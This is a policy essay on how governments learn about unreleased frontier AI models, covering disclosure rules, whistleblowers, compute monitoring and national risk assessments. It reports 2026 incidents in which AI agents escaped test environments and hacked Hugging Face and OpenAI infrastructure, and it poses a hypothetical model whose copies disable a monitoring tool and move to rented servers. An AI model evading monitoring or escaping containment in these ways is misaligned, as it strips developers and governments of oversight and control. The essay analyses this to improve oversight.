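A national government's main advantage over a joint panel is that it may be able to learn about models the public cannot use. AI companies have always had such models, because each one exists for weeks or months before its launch. The gap between their public and unreleased models now seems to be large. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Its sources say that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

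Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, and the staff who worry most are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the claim in the replies Mills quotes, and some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

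Companies also use these models themselves, before or without releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Much of this use is research on the next model, and a model doing this work may have access to source code, training systems and thousands of chips. If a company tests a model only just before public launch, the model could already have had this access for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on internal deployment, recommended that companies test a model for scheming, or secretly working against its developers, before they use it themselves.

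An assessment based on released models therefore lags behind what private models can do. If the lag is six months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, the best public model can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best private one can. If the length doubles every three months, as the British scenario team's figures suggest, the public model can handle tasks only a quarter as long. Outsiders don't know how long the lag is, so they cannot simply correct for it.

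The gap could soon become much harder to estimate. Mills reports that people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether the companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If they did, a government that tests only models on sale would have no new frontier models from them to test, while their research continued. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

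### What companies have to disclose

Four sets of rules or agreements cover most of what companies tell governments about frontier models.

| Arrangement | Who discloses | What | When | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK voluntary access | Developers that agree to | Access to a model for testing | By agreement, usually before release | AISI | None |
| US testing framework | Developers of the strongest American models, if they agree to | Access for tests of hacking ability | 30 days before release | Federal government | None |
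| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies offering the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU | Notice of the model, a risk report and serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of reaching a size threshold; risk report around release; first incident report within 2–15 days | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |

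#### Britain's voluntary access

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found the following year that the new British institute had been unable to access some developers' models. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which relied on media reports, that government planned a bill to make the companies' voluntary promises legally binding. Britain still has no such law.

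Voluntary access has produced good evidence, including AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. It may produce better evidence than a legal duty would, because a willing company can switch off its filters and lend the testers its engineers, while an unwilling one can hand over no more than the law requires. But a company can also refuse access, and it has the most reason to refuse when a model is behaving badly. If companies do this, the models AISI tests will be better behaved than frontier models as a whole.

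British access may also depend on the US government. In October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not explain the US government's role.

#### The unpublished American framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to finish a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and they met the deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when the White House called them in for a briefing. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News found that the White House had still not published the document on 10 September.

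The voluntary US framework tests AI models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Semafor reports that companies should submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and that cheaper AI software would be exempt. The government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

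The 30 days count back from a release date, so the framework does not cover a model that a company never intends to release. An earlier rule, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs that used more than 10^26 calculations, whether or not they planned to release the model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Keeping the framework secret also raises a fairness problem, because companies that have not read the rules can hardly decide whether to volunteer for them. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

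Semafor's columnist is less concerned, arguing that the government has no secret safety test worth seeing because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, the framework's real use is to give American cyber defenders and attackers a head start. That is a fair reason to hide the test questions, but not much of a reason to hide which models the framework covers or who receives the results.

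#### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has the heaviest penalties of the four, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose them on companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to have this risk.

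Most of this depends on whether the company has put the model on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under its preamble, a model inside a company's own European product counts as on the market, unless the model is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

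A model that helps to design its successor could fall on either side of that line. The company would argue that research is an internal process, and the Commission might reply that there would be no next product without it. The preamble was not written with this case in mind, and until somebody tests how it applies, a cautious official could not count on being told about such a model.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but their main report reaches the AI Office around the time of release. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an unauthorized location. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that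 they do.

#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the only one of the four that directly addresses internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of that risk. The act defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

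SB 53 imposes a light duty. The company does the assessment itself and sends the state a summary every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule the company chooses. The law gives no official the right to examine the model. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, equal to about 17 hours of sales for the smallest company subject to the internal-use rules.

Defenders of California's law see it as a way to gather evidence for stronger laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. So far, California relies more on trusting companies than on checking what they say. Ziosi et al. accept that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New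 York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, which makes it more important to get the details of California's right.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a government what a company has left out of its summary. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee why they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards heard from AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This was a good arrangement because the companies had to answer specific claims in public on the same day.

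SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A server engineer who notices something strange would have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Europe, the AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though most of the people with something to report work in California.

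Even a well-protected whistleblower may have only partial knowledge. Someone who has resigned has no inside knowledge of the models trained since, and a current employee may see only one team's work. Hearing from many insiders doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims, including that companies were close to fully automating their research. An official who read the letter would have learned that many insiders were worried, but would still not have known which model to ask about.

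### Chips, electricity and other outside signs

A government can also use sales records, grid connections and satellite photographs to estimate what a company is able to build, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses.

Suppose officials learn that a company has 100,000 chips in one place, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 per second, and could pass California's threshold of 10^26 calculations in about 29 days. The officials would know that the company could train a model above the threshold every month, but not whether it had, because it could use the same chips to answer customers' questions instead. They would know even less about how good any such model was, since a better training method can produce a better model with the same number of calculations.

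These signs are most useful for monitoring countries that won't answer questions, since a government could more simply ask its own companies. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation, and the Commerce Department to track where American chips go. IFP also proposes building the first fully verifiable data centre, where outsiders could check what the chips were doing without seeing everything the company was working on.

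Companies themselves give some signs of what they have not released. When an unreleased model solves a famous mathematics problem, anyone can infer that the company has a better model than its public one. And since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, American securities law has required it to tell investors about material risks to the business. Investor filings are an unusual way for an interior ministry to learn about a dangerous model, but a lawyer risks more by signing a false filing than by writing a vague summary for California.

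### How governments learned of the 2026 escapes

Several AI agents left their test environments in 2026, and these cases are the best evidence of how quickly such incidents become known. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and that the company had reduced their safeguards for the cybersecurity tests they were taking.

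OpenAI itself learned of the attack only from the victim. None of the reporting rules in the table would have shortened that delay, because every deadline starts when the company finds out. Even under a law that requires a report within 24 hours, a government could wait a month for the report if the company's monitoring misses the incident for that long.

Even then, the law may not have required a report. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to produce that deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them escape, so it is debatable whether the exception applies. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed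 a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

The British Parliament learned of the attack from the news. In her letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah MP also asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. Three days later, about six weeks or more after the attack, Narayan (2026) gave MPs an official account in *Artificial intelligence update*. He described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported, but did not say when ministers had first heard of each one. By 10 September, CBS News carried a report that Anthropic had revealed another hacking incident, the fourth of its kind.

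In AISI's own case, the institute had deliberately given an agent internet access, and the agent went beyond what its operators intended. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results. The government did not depend on a company to report the incident, but it had to admit that its own testers could make the same kind of mistake as the developers whose systems they test.

Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also said that all the affected organisations had met the cybersecurity standards in their jurisdictions. If both statements are right, the controls on the agents inside the AI companies and AISI mattered most, and tougher standards for hospitals and water companies would not have helped much. Britain has no power to inspect the controls at a company in San Francisco.

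Reports from victims may be the quickest official way for governments to learn of an incident. European data protection law already gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach that puts people's personal data at risk, whoever caused it. But the victim usually knows only that there was an intruder. It took someone with access to OpenAI's records to establish that hundreds of the company's agents were behind this breach.

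### Plans for reporting incidents and near misses

Britain and the United States are both working on better incident reporting. The system that Emil Michael is to build for the Super Intelligence Force will probably rely on companies to report voluntarily, unless Congress makes reporting compulsory. It will also need to define "incident". If the term covers only harm to people outside the company, a model that escapes without doing damage will not count, although its escape may be the most useful warning the government could get.

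In the British plans of 12 October, the Cabinet Office said that the government would look at how companies could identify and report near misses. It would also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to deal with autonomous systems that evade human oversight. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually handle. The Defence Investment Plan provides £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team to respond to such incidents.

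The words "look at" and "explore" leave much undecided, including who would have to report. The bill mainly concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A hospital could report that an AI agent had misbehaved on its network, but only the developer could report that 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate with each other in a laboratory. Ministers have not said that the duty would apply to developers.

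Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a scheme that NASA runs, and the regulator generally cannot use a report to punish them unless they acted deliberately or committed a crime. Pilots file tens of thousands of reports a year on events that would otherwise go unrecorded. An AI company has similar reasons to keep quiet about a system that escaped but did no harm, and fines alone give it a reason to define incidents so narrowly that it need not report them. Immunity for honest reports, combined with heavy penalties for concealment, would probably produce more information than either alone.

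The comparison with airlines is imperfect because an AI company's incident report might show its rivals that a certain kind of training works, while an airline's report of a near miss gives rivals only safety lessons.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the most thorough official list of gaps in Britain's oversight of AI. The country has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and companies need not produce evidence of safety before a release. Britain also lacks a power to halt a deployment when something goes wrong, safeguards for irreversible releases, clear liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The remaining three gaps concern access to models, internal deployment and incident reporting, and they largely determine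 whether a British risk assessment can be up to date.

The committee complains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that anything will happen if AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. A statutory power to require access would fix the first problem for companies with a large British presence, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would be harder to use against firms based in the United States and China. Britain could bar an uncooperative company from selling to British customers, but that threat would do little to secure access to a model the company wasn't planning to sell.

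The gap on internal deployment also covers training and containment. Grouping the three makes sense because the 2026 agents escaped from test environments, not from products. "Enforceable containment", the phrase in the committee's chapter heading, would mean that someone outside the company could check the containment measures. British law provides for no such check. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that the law fails to target the companies that create the systems. A developer that uses its own model internally has no separate customer to whom the existing rules could apply.

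The committee wants incident reporting to be mandatory. At present a company can tell AISI, the newspapers or nobody. Mandatory reporting would also let officials count incidents, which they need to do before they can say whether escapes are becoming more common. The companies' announcements in 2026 can't show this, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more.

The committee suggests combining targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety, because it does not think a single law would be enough. That is a large programme for a country without an AI bill. If ministers had to choose one measure to start with, a duty to report incidents would be the easiest, and it would produce evidence for deciding on the rest.

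The government would normally reply by about 18 January 2027. Before the report came out, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. That advice does not cover systems that companies only use internally. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact includes further requests, such as prompt incident reports, but it is not yet an agreement.

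### One unreleased model and four governments

Suppose a Californian company with billions of dollars in revenue finishes training a model called Heron on 1 February 2027. Heron is much better at AI research than anything on sale, and the company sets 10,000 copies to work on its successor. On 10 March several copies disable a monitoring tool and move their work to rented servers in Ireland. Staff notice six days later and shut them down before they do any damage. The company never sells Heron, but on 1 September it launches a smaller model trained partly on Heron's output.

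**London** might know the most or almost nothing, depending on a relationship between a few dozen people. If the company trusts AISI, British testers could be examining Heron in February and hear about the escape within hours. Otherwise, AISI will get the smaller model in August, or perhaps not even that.

**Washington** would have no right to know about Heron either. Under the voluntary framework, the company should offer the smaller model for hacking tests at the beginning of August. By then California should have received at least one summary of the risks of using Heron internally, probably by early May. If the company decides that the March escape counts as a critical safety incident, it has until the end of the month to report it, and state officials may pass the report on to the federal government. Senior officials might well hear sooner from an executive in an informal conversation,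 which would help them but give analysts nothing they could use.

**The EU** has stronger powers but less reason to use them. Running Heron on Irish servers does not by itself put it on the European market, so the company would say it had no obligations to the AI Office in March. For the smaller model, however, the AI Act requires technical documentation that describes the type and origin of the training data, and the AI Office can ask to see it. An attentive official could discover in September, seven months after Heron came into use, that much of the data came from a stronger model nobody had mentioned.

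Uruguay's government, like the public, would learn about the smaller model from the news. Uruguay has no frontier developer or testing agreement, and its market is too small for a threat of exclusion to give it much leverage. California must publish an anonymized summary of critical safety incidents each year, so the first official mention of the March escape that a Uruguayan civil servant could read might appear in January 2028, without the name of the company or the model.

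All four would be writing about the same risk, and none of them could be sure of knowing about Heron while it was doing its most important work. The simplest improvement would be for governments that do find out to tell the others. AISI already works with counterparts abroad, but a company willing to show Heron to British testers in confidence would be less willing if the results went to a dozen governments.

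### The case for keeping models secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their best models. The most serious is the risk of theft. A foreign intelligence service can learn what to steal from a description of what a model can do and where it runs, and each government office with access is another place to steal from. A report on how an AI agent escaped might also show criminals how to make their own agents escape.

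AI companies also have trade secrets. Training methods can be worth billions of dollars, and sometimes a rival only needs to learn that an approach works. Confidentiality rules don't fully solve this, because governments and companies hire from the same small pool of people, and a company might reasonably wonder where its secrets would end up. Onwurah's September letter asked how Britain's research funding agency, ARIA, would protect commercially valuable information after its chair took a senior job at Anthropic. One co-author of *Trust but Verify* has joined the Californian office that receives companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

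News of a breakthrough could also make the race worse. If a company announced a model a year ahead of everyone else's, its rivals might cut corners to catch up.

Concerns about trade secrets and security are mostly arguments against telling the public. Drug companies give regulators trial data that their competitors never see, and bank supervisors read loan records that would cause a panic if they leaked. Testers can also work on the company's own computers, so that the model weights stay there. SB 53 already lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

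A national risk assessment needs little of the sensitive material. Officials would want to know that Heron exists, roughly how it compares with public models, how many copies are running, what systems they can reach, and whether any have evaded control. None of that explains how to train Heron. The comparison with public models is the most sensitive item because it could move a share price, but the government could keep it confidential until a release or for a fixed period.

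TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation in September, and the company's policy paper supports common transparency standards and stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. A company has commercial reasons to prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but the request may still be sincere. The law's effect would depend on how it defines deployment. Heron would be exempt if deployment meant release to the public, but if it included putting 10,000 copies to work inside the company, officials would have heard about Heron by 1 February.

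*AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that companies tell the government about their internal systems in exchange for help with security and energy supplies. This could work where legislation has stalled, and companies can't easily buy protection from foreign spies elsewhere. But a government that has helped a company in this way may be slower to conclude that the company's model should be switched off.

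## Why few governments have produced such reports

The table lists the main documents in which governments, or people working for or with them, have examined catastrophic risk from AI. It includes two British documents that discuss AI but not loss of control, and one that is not public.

| Government | Document | Date | Authors and their standing | Method | Loss of control or superintelligence? | Public? |
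|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI scenarios by the Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Civil servants; not government policy | Scenarios | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Letter and primer from AISI's directors | November 2026 | Government testing body | Model tests, company figures | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | National Risk Register; Chronic Risks Analysis | 2026; 2025 | Government | Scored scenarios; workshops | No | Yes |
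| Britain | Science department's AI risk register | In use by February 2026 | Government | Not known | Yes | No |
| Norway | Superintelligence study by the Norwegian Board of Technology and NIM | December 2025 | Public bodies independent of ministers | Scenarios, legal analysis | Yes | Yes |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, updated 2025 and 2026 | State standards committee; official guidance | Grading of risks | Yes, briefly | Yes |
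| United States | Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment | October 2024 | RAND, under an act of Congress | Review of research | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Gladstone AI's action plan | March 2024 | State Department contractor | Interviews and research | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | *AI National Security Scenarios* | 2026 | Think-tank authors; official co-host | Scenario workshop | Yes | Yes |
| EU | None | – | – | – | – | – |

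Only four governments, about one in fifty, have a document that meets the criteria for backing, outlook, subject and publicity. They are Britain, Norway, China and the United States. The EU has no such document, although its code of practice asks companies to examine loss of control themselves.

The number of governments that have produced such reports depends on how much official backing a report needs to qualify. Independent public bodies wrote the Norwegian study, and outside contractors wrote both American ones. If only work by a government's own staff and committees counted, only Britain and China would qualify. If the report also had to estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI, as the British register does for a pandemic, no government would qualify.

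A looser definition raises the count to at least seven, which is still very few. Canada is the fifth if co-hosting a workshop is enough. The EU and the Netherlands also qualify if any state-backed study of AI's dangers counts, whether or not it covers loss of control. The EU has its committee's scenarios for the workplace. In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO (2026) has written AI safety scenarios, and *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024) analyses how AI affects the country's territorial, physical, economic and ecological security.

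### No access to the companies

Most countries have no frontier AI company. The Dutch government, for example, confirmed that the Netherlands depends on American suppliers for the most advanced AI. Ministries in these countries cannot inspect unreleased models, so their knowledge of what AI can do may be months out of date.

That would make a Dutch assessment less accurate, but it would not prevent one. Norway has no frontier developer either, and its study used published sources. The Canadian workshop needed a background paper and about 30 people for a day.

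The United States has the opposite problem. Most of the leading developers are American, and officials can contact their chief executives directly, yet people outside government wrote both of the country's completed assessments. RAND wrote the larger one by reviewing research that a team in any country could have read. Private groups have also had to bring officials together. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, held a forum in the US Capitol on AGI and loss of control. According to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), participants discussed which warning signs to look for and which "no-regrets" actions the government could take.

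Officials in a country without AI companies may also feel that AGI is somebody else's problem. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* argues that because Canada will not build AGI, it has every reason to influence the rules while it still can. Canada has limited influence over Washington and Beijing, but a country can benefit from assessing a danger it cannot control, as Caribbean governments do when they carefully assess hurricanes.

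### Too few technical staff

The UN's scientific panel found that small governments lack AI specialists. They may also lack outside help. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) observe that New Zealand has no surrounding network of think tanks, universities and large companies that develop long-term views on a range of subjects.

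A shortage of technical staff limits some kinds of assessment more than others. Testing whether a model can break into a secure network requires engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. But every government already has lawyers, who can work on legal questions such as whether a Norwegian court could overrule a system in a foreign data centre. Five people led the Norwegian project, two from the Board of Technology and three from the human rights institution.

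Britain's AISI has one of the strongest technical teams of any government, but the country's National Risk Register still has no entry on loss of control. This suggests that a lack of skilled staff may not be the main obstacle.

### Methods designed for floods and earthquakes

Boyd and Wilson argue that the usual tools of government are poorly suited to unprecedented catastrophes. Risk registers tend to rely on historical data, which can make their numbers look more precise than they are. They may also leave out most of the total risk, because the rarest disasters can be far larger than the rest. New Zealand's 2019 disaster strategy focused on natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis and did not mention global catastrophic risks.

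They also criticize discounting, the practice of counting a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. At a typical rate of 3.5% a year, a loss 50 years away counts for only 18% of its full size. This might help explain why governments neglect supervolcanoes, but it doesn't explain their neglect of AI well, because a loss ten years away still counts for 71%.

Analysts have already adapted existing methods to AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes its severity threshold from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to decide which events matter nationally. An event in which an AI system causes harm below the threshold is a "deviation". Above it, loss of control is "bounded" if people could still contain the system, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" if the harm is permanent and as severe as it could be. OpenAI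 contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident would be either a deviation or a bounded loss of control, depending on the cost of the damage.

The Australian survey similarly borrowed the British scoring system. Neither example solves the problem of estimating likelihood, but officials can leave a likelihood blank, as the Government Office for Science did. *Baseline and trajectory of AI*, part of a scenario study by the Dutch institute Clingendael, warns that scenario planning is very difficult because nobody knows how much room AI has left to improve, but the institute did the study anyway.

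### Economic and strategic interest

A government that wants AI companies' cooperation has a reason not to publish a study of how their products might cause a disaster. The Dutch government's 2026 international AI strategy has three goals: becoming more competitive, becoming less dependent on foreign AI while securing access to the best models, and making sure people use AI responsibly and safely. A frank report on superintelligence would help with the third goal, but it might annoy the companies whose cooperation the government needs for the first two.

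There are small signs of this kind of discomfort. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) reports that when the first version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in 2024, the Irish member of its expert panel recorded a concern that the tone was too negative. This may be because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, or the panel member may simply have thought the tone was wrong. According to the same paper, many countries, including China and France, worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about its dangers.

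Wanting to compete in AI does not always stop governments or companies from raising these risks. China is trying hard to overtake the United States, yet it has published a framework that covers loss of control. Britain wants AI investment and has published more on the subject than anyone else. In Germany, the digital industry's lobby group, Bitkom, has asked for more preparation. Companies that want to sell AI also want to know how much the economy will change. Bitkom's *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026) treats the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, as plausible though not certain. It expects the effects to be at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, over a much shorter period.

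Economic interest probably affects what a government is willing to write more than whether it writes anything. Officials can mention loss of control in one line of a long framework, as China's standards committee did, without upsetting an industry.

### Joint reports as a substitute

A busy ministry could reasonably decide that it doesn't need its own report because Yoshua Bengio and a hundred other experts have already written one. It could also use other joint reports. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* lists ten priority risks, ten benefits and ten policy priorities, and could serve almost unchanged as a ministerial briefing.

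Norway and the United States both have their own studies, and neither is listed among the countries that nominated members to the advisory panel for Bengio's second report. This is consistent with countries on the panel feeling less need for a national assessment, but two countries are not much evidence. Britain also does not fit the pattern, since its government commissioned the joint report, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes, but has kept writing its own assessments.

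Climate change is a better test because it has a longer history. The UN's climate panel has published joint reports since 1990, and many countries still assess what a warmer climate would do to their own roads, farms and coasts. Since 2008, British law has required a national climate risk assessment every five years. British officials take the science from the joint report and write the rest themselves.

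### Secrecy

Some governments may have written such reports without publishing them. New Zealand has a national risk register that the public cannot read. Boyd and Wilson report that it apparently covers 42 risks, from natural hazards to economic crises. After the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, officials released part of a summary of the terrorism entry in response to a formal request from journalists. The entry rated the threat as very high after the attacks, but readers could not tell what the rating had been beforehand, which they most needed to know.

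Officials have some good reasons for secrecy, since an entry might reveal a weak point or damage relations with another country. A less respectable reason is that a minister with no plan for a rogue AI system may prefer not to tell the public about the risk. Boyd and Wilson describe transparency as a "commitment device" because a government that has disclosed a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it.

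Secrecy cannot explain the lack of scenario studies elsewhere, since Norway and Britain wrote theirs from public material. Governments can also publish shortened versions of classified risk registers, as Britain does. New Zealand, for example, has no frontier AI laboratories to protect, so an entry on loss of control would contain little that a foreign spy could use.

### The belief that the risk is distant or speculative

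Some officials have surely read about superintelligence and concluded that it is not worth a report. Serious researchers would agree with them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect practical bottlenecks to slow AI down, and they call it a "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they explain that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Electricity was a normal technology in this sense, and it changed almost everything. Their original essay distinguishes what AI can do in a laboratory from how fast people adopt it. A model may pass a medical exam years before hospitals reorganise around it, which gives people time to find and fix problems. On this view, a sudden loss of control is unlikely because society hands over control gradually.

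The economic data so far support their view. AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, as Benjamin Todd, who thinks AGI could come soon, concedes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Sceptics also have reason to distrust the vocabulary. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, judges that the definitions of AGI used in business are mostly marketing, and that science fiction has distorted how the public sees real research. A ministry that set out to assess "AGI" might therefore end up relying on a definition meant for marketing.

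Studying rogue superintelligence also takes analysts' time away from more immediate problems with AI. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, has four scenarios about everyday life with AI. In one, a woman with good credit applies for 22 flats and gets an instant rejection each time. She suspects that landlords' software has marked her down because her brother visits at night to look after her son. Such software doesn't require superintelligence, and a housing regulator could do something about it this year.

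#### The case for assessing it anyway

A government can find out whether the sceptics are right by assessing the risk from AI. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to look for large asteroids that might hit the Earth. Astronomers have since found more than 90% of those at least a kilometre across, and none of them is on course to hit us in the next century. The result was reassuring, and much more useful than an official's hunch that the risk wasn't serious.

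Superintelligence risk is harder to assess than asteroid risk, because astronomers can count asteroids but superintelligence does not exist yet. Still, a report could settle parts of the argument between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics, though not all of it. If bottlenecks are going to slow AI down, officials can name them and check every year whether they remain. They can also measure how quickly hospitals and ministries hand decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves urged governments to gather more evidence on AI risks, so they object more to panic than to assessment.

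The objection about attention is stronger against a large programme than against a report. A study on the Norwegian scale would take a few people away from other work for some months. There is a real danger that everyone writing it will already fear superintelligence, but including a sceptic or two on the team would address this.

Disbelief does not explain some of the gaps either. The European Commission's president said in 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, but the Commission has published no assessment of the consequences. In the Netherlands, Aerdts (2026), a state secretary at the economics ministry, told parliament that she shared experts' concerns about the risks of increasingly autonomous AI assistants, including the risk to human control. KION, an American television station, reported that in 2024 Policy Horizons Canada ranked "Artificial intelligence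 runs wild" sixth on a list of possible disruptions and placed it about six years away.

#### When forecasters expect AGI

Experts disagree too much about when AGI will arrive for a government to conclude that they consider it distant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May, which asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute used a demanding definition. The AI had to be on general sale and able to beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the useful work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

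The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Governments plan for floods that have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, so they have reason to plan for AGI even if these dates sound far off.

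AGI is not itself a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of harm. The definition could also make the danger seem further away than it is, because a system that cannot yet do the work of a good tax lawyer might still be able to copy itself onto other people's servers.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. When the same survey opened, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Eighteen days later, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, although going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, and recent doublings have taken months.

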